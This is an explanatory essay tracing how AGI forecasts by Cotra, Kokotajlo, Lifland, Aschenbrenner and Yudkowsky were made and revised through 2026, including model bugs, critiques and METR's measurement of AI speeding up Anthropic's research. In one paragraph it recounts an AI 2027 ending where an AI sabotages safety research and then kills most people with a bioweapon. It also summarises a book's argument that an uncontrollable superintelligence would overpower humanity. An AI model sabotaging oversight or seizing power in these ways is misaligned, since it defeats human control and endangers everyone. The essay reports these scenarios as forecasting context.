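These medians are 36 years apart, and definitions explain none of the gap. Expectations about how fast employers would adopt AI don't explain it either, because the question is about when AI could do the jobs.

Kokotajlo used the same kind of forecasting model as Cotra but thought training would need far less computation. He expected an AI model to learn mostly from short tasks, with a few long ones as a "cherry on top". He suggested 100 trillion data points in which the model predicts the next moment, plus 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds (about 12 days) each. If a moment is about a second, each part comes to 10¹⁴ seconds of experience, so adding the long tasks would only double the computation. If all 100 trillion data points had to last 12 days, training would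 need about a million times as much computation as the short tasks alone.

By then Cotra agreed that language models plus "tinkering" were the most likely route. She expected more tinkering than Kokotajlo did, because models were still bad at learning new things during use and easy to trip up with unusual inputs. Companies could raise spending quickly for a few years before they would need new chip factories. Kokotajlo thought transformative AI would probably arrive within that period, while Cotra thought it would probably come later.

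Erdil gave about a 50% chance that a model like Davidson's captured most of what mattered. He said that fully trusting it would have put him near Cotra's date. If it was wrong, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a long wait. He got from 13 years to 40 mainly by doubting the model rather than by changing its inputs. He also thought Kokotajlo had left too little room for things to go wrong. Kokotajlo replied that nobody adjusts Moore's law, the long-running trend of chip improvement, for project overruns.

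During the debate, Cotra said that Kokotajlo's 2020 views had been more correct than hers about how people would build transformative AI and how fast it would progress. But both had expected useful products sooner. In comments added later under *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo kept his median at 2027, which he would revise several times from 2025 on. Another participant, apparently Cotra, wrote that her dates had moved much earlier because AI had improved almost twice as fast as she expected on tasks that take a person a few hours, although she was still waiting for an AI agent that could reliably book her flights.

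### Aschenbrenner's case for 2027

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, made the 2027 date well known outside forecasting circles. His long essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", by which he meant AI that could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He did not give a probability.

Aschenbrenner extended two trends. The computation used to train the best models was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms had the effect of about another threefold increase, so effective computation grew roughly tenfold a year. That is very close to the 10.7-fold that Crox later reported. He also included what he called "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools or time to reason. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, four years later,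 to a smart high-school student. He thought another four years of similar growth should bring a jump of the same size, taking AI from student to expert.

The growth rates were sound, but much of the argument depends on the school comparison. Cotra had criticised this kind of reasoning in her interview with Filan three years earlier. She said that forecasters who extrapolate from how impressive AI seems have to choose a scale, and different scales give very different dates. One of her examples was AI that acts first like a baby, then a toddler, then a first-grader. GPT-4 could outdo most high-school students in an exam and still fail at errands they would find easy, so it had no clear place on Aschenbrenner's scale.

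He also explained why the chances of AGI arriving should be concentrated in the 2020s. A company can go from spending millions of dollars on a model to billions only once, and eventually another tenfold increase would take a noticeable share of the economy. If AGI had not arrived by then, progress would slow and the wait could be long. Cotra and Kokotajlo had discussed the same limit in 2023.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares refuse to give a date

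Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned about AI, rejected attempts to forecast when AGI will arrive. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argued that people can predict that AGI will come but almost never when. Researchers keep making progress, and the human brain proves that a solution exists. He thought this was enough to expect AGI eventually, without knowing who will build it or how, but that predicting a date requires knowing much more. He pointed out that people foresaw aeroplanes and nuclear weapons but did not foresee that they would arrive in 1903 and 1945.

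He split the timing into three unknowns: how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to plot on a graph, and it helps little in predicting when AGI will arrive. In 1988, Moravec forecast AGI by 2010 on the basis that supercomputers would reach 10 trillion operations per second, his estimate for the brain. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but AGI did not follow.

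Yudkowsky saw no reason why an AI should need as much computation as a brain or as evolution. He noted that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer. He also thought that estimates based on today's methods would usually be too high, because researchers look for methods that need less computation and rarely forget the ones they have found. And he observed that Cotra's median was 30 years away, which matched an old joke that AI forecasts always put AGI 30 years away.

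Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Yudkowsky had mistaken an attempt to bound the date for an attempt to pinpoint it. Cotra's report didn't assume that transformative AI would come from the methods of 2020. That is a fair defence of the method, but Cotra did publish a median of 2050, which most readers remembered.

The later evidence helps both sides. Cotra's worst error was in algorithmic progress, the part of the model that represents growing knowledge. Yudkowsky had said that growing knowledge was much harder to graph than hardware. But the model gives a reasonable-looking date once that number is corrected, which is hard to reconcile with his view that such estimates are worthless. Alexander adds that scaling has continued without the change of method Yudkowsky expected. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that reasoning models, which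 do extra computation while they work on an answer, are such a change. It also points out that nematodes, a kind of worm, account for most of the computation in the evolution anchor, and argues that a method that produces such a figure deserves no trust elsewhere. Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancel out, so removing them barely changes the result.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, took the distinction between outcome and timing further in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by separating easy calls from hard ones. For example, it is easy to predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water, but impossible to predict where each molecule will end up. They regard human extinction as an easy call if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. They argue that developers can't choose or check the goals of systems trained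 this way, that very few possible goals are compatible with human survival, and that a much more capable opponent would win one way or another. None of these steps depends on when superintelligence is built. They treat the date as a hard call because it depends on discoveries, budgets and political decisions.

Many critics reject one or more of those steps, but the position is consistent. An outcome can be predictable even if its date is not, as long as every likely path leads to it. Extinction may not be as predictable as the melting ice, though, since developers might learn to shape an AI's goals before they build a superintelligence.

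Yudkowsky has occasionally given dates. In 1999, as a teenager, he gave 2020 as the most realistic estimate for a self-improving AI that would far surpass humanity, and in 2021 he brought up the failed prediction himself. A commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* says he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. If he meant the odds literally, his median date for extinction was no later than that. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, he guessed that scaling it up would not be enough for AGI, which would take surprisingly long. Even then, he thought parents conceiving a child that month had only "a fair chance" of seeing the child reach kindergarten.

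*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* says Yudkowsky's forecast was much better than Cotra's. The commenter who described the bet is less sure, because Yudkowsky never published an official timeline to compare with hers. Yudkowsky deserves credit for saying in 2021 that dates like 2050 were probably too late, as most forecasters have since moved in that direction. But Cotra published her probabilities and the assumptions behind them, so Crox could find the number that was wrong.

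## Why the AI 2027 authors moved their dates later in 2025

Kokotajlo and Lifland, like Cotra, publish the assumptions behind their dates, so outsiders can check why the dates change. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. They changed their dates partly because of new evidence about AI, but more because of errors and omissions in the model they had published with *AI 2027*.

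### The two records of medians

The AI Futures Project published a history of both forecasters' predictions in January 2026. Both now use "AGI" to mean TED-AI, but several of their older predictions were for other milestones or for no particular one.

**Daniel Kokotajlo**

| Stated | Median | Milestone | Reason given for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | Machine intelligence equal to human | – (converted from a 30% chance by 2040) |
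| Early 2020 | about 2050 | Human-level machine intelligence | None (converted from a 40% chance by 2040) |
| November 2020 | 2030 | "Point of no return" | None |
| August 2021 to early 2022 | 2029 | Not specified | None |
| December 2022 | 2027 | Not specified | None, though he joined OpenAI that year |
| November 2023 | 2027 | AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs | No change |
| February 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | AGI | No change |
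| February 2025 | 2028 | AGI | A new forecasting model, and a slowdown in gains from pretraining |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | AGI | A conversation with the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | AGI | Events running slower than in *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | TED-AI | The December 2025 model |

**Eli Lifland**

| Stated | Median | Milestone | Reason given for the change |
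|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Transformative AI | – |
| July 2022 | 2050 | Transformative AI | AI did far better than he had predicted on two tests, MATH and MMLU |
| January 2024 | 2038 | AGI | Forgotten, but probably GPT-4 and Cotra's revision |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | AGI | Partly time spent with people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | 2032 | AGI | Early results from his own model, and high AI scores on research tasks |
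| April 2025 | 2031 | TED-AI | The finished model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | TED-AI | Corrections to the model, and "downlift" |
| November 2025 | 2035 | TED-AI | Interim results from the next model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | TED-AI | The December 2025 model, with adjustments |

Kokotajlo's median fell by 20 years during 2020, the year GPT-3 came out. However, the two figures behind that drop don't measure the same thing. The first is a rough conversion, and the second refers to a point of no return that could come before AGI. How much GPT-3 itself changed his forecast is unknown.

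He then kept 2027 as his estimate for more than two years, so the time left until AGI shrank from about four and a half years to two and a half. It grew again to about three and a half years in his February 2025 estimate and almost five in his January 2026 estimate.

In 2021 Lifland discounted early dates to allow for the selection effect among people who work on AI. By mid-2024 he was spending a lot of time with people who expected AGI soon, and he thinks this is partly why he brought his own date three years closer.

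### What AI 2027 predicted

On 3 April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that superhuman AI would change the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. In their scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain has an AI that makes its software research 1.5 times as fast in early 2026. A year later the AI is close to automating all coding, and China steals a copy. The AI then takes over the rest of the research, improves itself and becomes superintelligent by about the end of 2027.

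AI 2027 has two endings. In one, OpenBrain carries on despite signs that its AI is sabotaging safety research, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from 2026, Lifland said that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they began writing in early 2024. Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things except long projects, where it has to notice its own mistakes and change course. Developers had done little training on such projects, so he thought a few more tenfold increases might be enough. He also couldn't find a benchmark that seemed likely to take AI past 2027 to master.

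Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 by the time the scenario came out, though 2027 was still the year the authors thought most likely. In comments under the forum post *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, he wrote that the team had considered moving the whole story back a year but decided that this would take too long and would not change the implications. A footnote on the front page explained that their medians were somewhat later, but it was easy to miss under a title that named a year. In a paragraph added to the introduction on 22 November 2025, they wrote, "we don't know exactly when AGI will be built".

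### The April 2025 model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) described the scenario's accompanying model, which forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, the group's headline milestone before it adopted Automated Coder. The model started from the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes succeeds at 80% of the software tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes.

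METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and about every three and a half months since 2024, though the faster figure came from only a few models. If this growth continues at a steady rate, the wait for a given horizon is

t = d × log₂(H/h)

where h is today's horizon, H is the horizon required and d is the doubling time. The logarithm counts the doublings still to come. Lifland and Jurkovic used 15 minutes for h, the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025, and 4.5 months for d. For H, Lifland chose ten years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 80,000 times as long as 15 minutes, or 16.3 doublings. They would take 73 months and end in April 2031.

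Jurkovic thought an H of one and a half months of work would be enough, which brings the date forward by more than two years. Lifland had set H so high because METR's tasks are tidier than real work. The tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people METR timed were often new to the code.

Lifland and Jurkovic also allowed for growth that speeds up. In this "superexponential" case, to which Lifland gave a 45% chance, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and n doublings take

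t = d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

The same 16.3 doublings now take only 37 months, which gives April 2028. The full model gave earlier dates for both steady growth (September 2028) and accelerating growth (January 2027), mainly because it assumed AI would greatly speed up AI research well before it could replace programmers.

Their second method, "benchmarks and gaps", began with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. They guessed when AI would match the best people on these tasks, then added time for the differences between the tests and a real job, such as huge codebases and vague instructions. Lifland's central guesses for these gaps add up to about three and a half years at the 2024 pace of progress. Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 in February, mainly because of an early version of this argument.

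The resulting medians for a superhuman coder were later than the story in most cases. FutureSearch is a forecasting company that contributed three forecasters.

| Forecast, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | 2027 | 2027 | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgement | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

Lifland's overall forecast was two to three years later than his models' results because he suspected that the models were missing something or contained mistakes.

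### titotal's critique

AI 2027's two timelines models contained mistakes. In May, after early feedback, Lifland moved their medians to 2029 and 2030. In June, a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique whose title called the models "bad". The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) accepts several of titotal's points and rejects most of the rest.

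The most important error concerned how much AI speeds up research. If AI makes research 1.1 times as fast today and 8.5 times as fast once superhuman coders arrive, the gain over normal speed grows from 0.1 to 7.5. Lifland and Jurkovic meant to interpolate this gain on a logarithmic scale, which gives a halfway gain of √(0.1 × 7.5), or 0.87, and a research speed of 1.87 times normal. Their code interpolated the total speed instead, which gave a halfway speed of √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06 times normal. This mistake alone moved the forecast date for the superhuman coder about nine months earlier.

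The corrections, combined with points from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the authors' own fixes, moved the median of the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors paid each critic $500. They think a model that still gives 30% supports their main claim that 2027 was a serious possibility. That is fair, but the original figure was partly the result of a coding error.

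titotal also objected to the superexponential curve. Even an infinite number of doublings takes only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028 whatever its starting point. Suppose AI could handle only one-second tasks in March 2025, instead of 15-minute ones. With steady growth, Lifland's date would move almost four years later. With accelerating growth it would move by five months. A forecast that barely depends on how good AI is today needs strong independent reasons for the shape of its curve.

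The authors give two reasons to expect accelerating growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, with each doubling taking less time than the last. First, an AI that beats people at everything should manage tasks of any length, and steady doubling never reaches an infinite length. Second, a system that can complete a 100-year project needs few new skills for a 500-year one, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires many. They admit they argued this poorly in April, but now think the 45% chance they gave accelerating growth was too low. Lifland gave it a 90% chance in the next model.

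Both arguments are plausible for the long run, but the date depends on when the curve bends, which neither argument establishes. Lifland told AXRP that the difficulty of choosing the curve's shape is perhaps the method's biggest limitation. He chooses it mostly by intuition about how much harder longer tasks are, and gives a little weight to past data. If he is right, AI's success rate should eventually fall less steeply as tasks get longer, but he thinks this may not be happening yet.

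titotal thought that nobody should base life decisions on a model with so little evidence behind it. The authors replied that people can't avoid such decisions. Someone who enrols in law school is betting that AGI won't arrive soon enough to waste the degree, even if they never put a number on it. A flawed model plus judgement seemed better to them than judgement alone.

The bug did less damage to the scenario than to the model because the team hadn't derived the scenario from the model. They worked on both in parallel and mostly used the model as a sanity check. A team member estimated in the discussion under *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* that the timelines model got about 5% as much effort as the scenario. Almost none of the scenario's many reviewers seem to have looked at the model. This also means the model never provided much independent support for 2027.

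### Evidence from 2025

In July, Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033. Besides the corrections, he cited "downlift", evidence that AI tools had slowed some developers down. A METR study had found that people systematically overestimate how much AI helps them, and forecasters had been relying on such impressions. Jurkovic had guessed that AI tools were already making algorithmic progress 3–30% faster, and in a survey at Anthropic some researchers claimed that AI had more than doubled their productivity. If AI was helping less than its users believed, it was also less likely to speed up its own development soon.

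The 80% time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete 80% of the time, grew more slowly than the April model's central estimates implied, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did well on the 50% horizon late in the year. An AI can improve quickly at the longest tasks it sometimes completes while remaining unreliable at shorter ones, and a company that wanted to replace its programmers would care about reliability.

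Kokotajlo gave less detail about his own changes. In August he said he broadly agreed with Greenblatt's view of AGI timelines, and in November he said events seemed to be going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. He didn't name a particular result that changed his mind in either remark.

### The December 2025 model in three stages

At the end of December the AI Futures Project replaced both April methods with the AI Futures Model, which simulates progress inside a leading AI company. The model has three stages that share the same formulas, but different factors matter most in each.

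The first stage runs until the Automated Coder, which can replace the company's whole coding staff. It relies mainly on extrapolating METR's time horizons.

The second stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher. Coding is no longer the obstacle, so progress depends on research taste. The stage passes quickly if the first Automated Coder already has good taste, if taste improves fast with more training, and if faster coding helps research a lot. Faster coding might not help much, because experiments would still have to wait for time on expensive chips.

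In the third stage, AI does all the research and improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. Each improvement helps the AI find the next one, but the remaining ideas are harder to find, so better taste alone may not keep progress accelerating. In the April forecasts, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the last, which produces an explosion. In the new model's central case, each doubling would take 1.2 times as long as the last if only taste were improving. Doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as sharply as in the April forecasts. The growing supply of chips also drives progress, so superintelligence can still arrive without an explosion, but it would take longer.

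### From the trend line to a forecast

According to the AI Futures Project, both forecasters used a doubling time of 5.5 months in December 2025, and Kokotajlo required an 80% horizon of three working years, or 6,000 hours, for an Automated Coder. Reaching that from the 15-minute horizon of March 2025 takes log₂(24,000), or 14.6, doublings. At 5.5 months each, they take 80 months, so the simple formula, before any adjustments, puts the end of the first stage in November 2031.

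The starting horizon has little effect on the projected date. If the 80% horizon had reached, say, 30 minutes by the end of 2025, the remaining 13.6 doublings would end in March 2032. A factor-of-two error in the starting horizon shifts the date by only one doubling time. The doubling time matters much more, since adding a month to it delays the date by over a year.

Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was late 2029, at least two years before either result. The model departs from the formula in three ways:

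- **Slower growth in inputs.** The model ties the horizon to effective computation instead of to the calendar. Companies can't keep multiplying their chips and staff at recent rates, so a doubling of the horizon will take longer in calendar time.
- **Help from AI.** As AI takes over more coding, algorithms improve faster and doublings come sooner.
- **Accelerating horizons.** Each doubling of the horizon requires less additional progress than the last.

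The third change has by far the largest effect. When Kokotajlo replaced accelerating growth with steady growth and left his other settings alone, the forecast date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. That is later than the simple formula's result, probably because slower growth in chips and staff outweighs AI's help. But with a doubling time of about four months, the pace since 2024, even steady growth gave a date of 2030. Kokotajlo doubted this pace would last. He thought it came from a rapid increase in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and that companies could not keep increasing it so fast for much longer.

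METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing just one of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters, how much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets, can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. It uses effective computation to estimate the share of AI research that a system can automate, and assumes that this share never reaches 100%. Its median date for 99% automation is 2032.

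This offers some reassurance that an estimate in the early 2030s doesn't depend on the disputed curve. But it is weak independent confirmation, because METR simplified the AI Futures Model rather than building a new one, spent about 15 hours on it, and based its settings on educated guesses. METR concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

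### Where the extra years came from

The AI Futures Project compared its old and new models by running both with Lifland's central settings. The forecast arrival of a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one.

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding | 2 years |
| New estimates for time horizons and other settings | 1 year |
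| Slower growth in the leading company's chips and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |

The first row combines two corrections. The April model left out diminishing returns. If AI doubled the output of a company's researchers, algorithms in the model improved twice as fast forever. In reality, the easy improvements run out and the same effort achieves less. The new model also has a smaller speedup from AI in the years before full automation. About half of that reduction comes from fixing the bug that titotal found, and the rest comes from a more pessimistic way of estimating the speedup in those years.

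Only about seven months of the five-year delay come from disappointing 80% time horizons. The authors say better modelling changed their views more than new evidence did. The five-year figure also depends on which version of the old model they compare against. The delay is three and a quarter years against the version with steady horizon growth, which had given September 2028.

The forecasters' own medians moved less than the model's. Lifland had never fully trusted the April version, and he now thought his own overall date of 2030 for a superhuman coder looked better than the model's. He also adjusted the new results, putting the Automated Coder about a year and a half later to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a shortage of training data. He put TED-AI about a year and a half earlier because the model leaves out the help AI could give to chip-making and the wider economy.

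Kokotajlo kept the model's median, although it conflicted with his intuition that an Automated Coder was no more than five years away. He spread his probabilities more widely around it, with a 9% chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. He also had private information that pointed to earlier dates and expected his next revision to move his forecast earlier, as it did in April 2026.

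### How newspapers reported the change

Many people learned of the new model through headlines such as The Guardian's "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project responded by listing errors in the coverage.

The Guardian, The Independent, the Daily Mirror and The Washington Post compared the old modal year, 2027, with the date the new model gives when every setting is at its median. The Washington Post also compared 2027 with Kokotajlo's new median. All four presented the default forecast on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, although the page stated that it used Lifland's settings. The Guardian, the Daily Mirror and the business magazine Inc. also implied that the authors had once been confident about 2027.

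The authors accepted some of the blame because they hadn't prominently displayed their old medians or their new modal year. They switched the website's default to Kokotajlo's settings and published the full history of their medians. Kokotajlo's date for AGI appears to have moved by about three and a half years if his new median is compared with the old modal year, but it moved by about two and a half years from median to median.

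## Why the AI 2027 authors moved their dates earlier in 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier three times in 2026. They made modest changes in April and August because of new data and a new method. In November they made a much larger change, mostly because of one outside study of Anthropic.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
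| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | "Likely" in 2027 | "Likely" in 2027 |

The first three rows give medians, and the last row is for a harder milestone. Lifland's August median for that milestone can't have been earlier than January 2030, so he moved it by at least two years in under three months.

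### How AI 2027's predictions held up

In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what had happened. A quantity that changed half as fast as in the scenario scored 50%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

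Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace when averaged by category. Averaging individual predictions instead gives 75%, which the two authors thought a worse guide. The result also depends on which forecast is used for comparison. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the April 2025 model, but at 66% of the pace on the graph the authors had originally shown, because that graph contained an error.

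In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating all coding at the start of 2027 to superintelligence at the end of that year, or from 21 to 33 months after the scenario came out. At 65% of that pace, the same progression would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in chips and staff, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

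They raised their estimate of the pace to about 75% in July and to 70–90% in August. By August they had dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so part of the rise may come from scoring a different set of predictions. The scenario's account of mid-2026 was also less accurate than its account of early 2026. For example, China had not merged its companies' AI projects, and a survey measure of how much the public thinks about AI had barely moved.

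If real progress stays at 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. But the scenario's progress speeds up sharply in 2027 because AI takes over the research. The scenario's good record for 2025 and early 2026 is only weak evidence that this speedup will happen.

### April: a faster trend and a lower bar

The April revision kept the time-horizon method but changed its inputs. METR had published Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of its measurements that added long tasks and removed some flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the new version, put the growth in horizons at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. METR's original estimate was a doubling every seven months, which implied 3.3-fold growth a year.

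According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for AI time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5, because Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the fast trend seen since 2024. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three working years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

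The simple extrapolation formula, t = d × log₂(H/h), shows how much each of his changes matters. As before, the table starts from the 15-minute horizon of March 2025.

| Doubling time (d) | Required horizon (H) | Doublings needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 14.6 | November 2031 |
| 5.5 months | 1 year | 13.0 | February 2031 |
| 4 months | 3 years | 14.6 | January 2030 |
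| 4 months | 1 year | 13.0 | July 2029 |

The shorter doubling time alone brings the date forward by 22 months, and the lower bar alone by nine. Together they bring it forward by 28 months. Kokotajlo's actual median moved by only about 18 months, probably because later doublings were already faster in his full model. Lifland's change to the doubling time shortens any forecast wait by 18%, and his wait was longer to begin with.

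The shorter doubling time was the more important change and had better evidence, since several new models supported it. The lower horizon requirement for an Automated Coder was a matter of judgement, because no measurement shows what horizon one needs. The faster trend may not last. In December, Kokotajlo had doubted that companies could keep increasing reinforcement learning fast enough to sustain it, and *METR Time Horizons* still predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 for much the same reason.

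The authors also pointed to demand for coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. The authors gave a little weight to company researchers' repeated predictions that AI research would soon be automated. Both median dates for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier, to roughly mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and mid-2033 for Lifland.

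### August: measuring how much AI helps engineers

By August the group had found a method it preferred. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, named two "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from time horizons. The first is that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. The second is that people disagree strongly about how much the growth in horizons will accelerate.

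The new method uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the authors track uplift minus one and assume that it doubles at regular intervals. The wait is then

t = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

where u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists and d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's estimates were 2 for u, 20 for U and five months for d. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives May 2028.

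The endpoint matters much less here than with time horizons. The group's full model implied an uplift of 32 for an Automated Coder instead of 20, but using 32 delays the date by less than four months. Uncertainty about today's uplift matters more. An uplift of 4 today would put the date at September 2027, and 1.2 would put it at May 2029.

The available evidence on how much AI speeds up developers allows a wide range of estimates. METR (2026) had timed open-source developers working with and without AI. With AI, those who had taken part in an earlier study took about 18% less time and new recruits about 4% less, which correspond to uplifts of 1.22 and 1.04. Both results were also consistent with no effect. METR thought the true figures could be much higher, because people who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to do tasks without it.

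Anthropic's employees, by contrast, reported an average uplift of 4 in an internal survey in April. METR (2026) had recommended, in a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports that spring, that the company reframe such surveys, question more people and offer finer-grained answer choices.

The authors also took the growth rate from the surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. They lengthened the doubling time to three and a half months because the latest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. Lifland and colleagues accepted that employees probably exaggerate, but argued that this would distort the growth rate only if the exaggeration was growing.

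A third method extrapolated the leading AI company's revenue to the level the authors would expect once coding is automated. But revenue growth can mislead. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of the acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total, since Anthropic was growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold.

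All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the methods share most of the same model and he guessed the inputs to all three. The authors acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their views.

| Automated Coder, August 2026 | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
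|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

From August, the group also based all its forecasts on the assumption that AI development would go as fast as was technically possible. Before then, some of its forecasters had assumed that governments would not slow AI down, although its documentation implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns.

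### METR's study of Anthropic

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave the group a much more direct measure of how much AI was speeding up AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) has the fullest account of METR's methods. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

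Anthropic called this kind of access "employee-like" in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), but METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This finding applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and checkable answers. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was "developing its artificial intelligence systems" twice as quickly, which suggests a broader speed-up than METR measured.

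The main public evidence is a company version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year, but since October 2025 they had gained about 29 points a year, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. That is a 1.9-fold increase, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave increases of 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold.

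When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for the gap. The index may have understated the speed-up at Anthropic because the company tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do, or the earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. METR called this estimate substantially uncertain.

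Readers can't check that guess, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details might help rival developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full evidence may not be conclusive.

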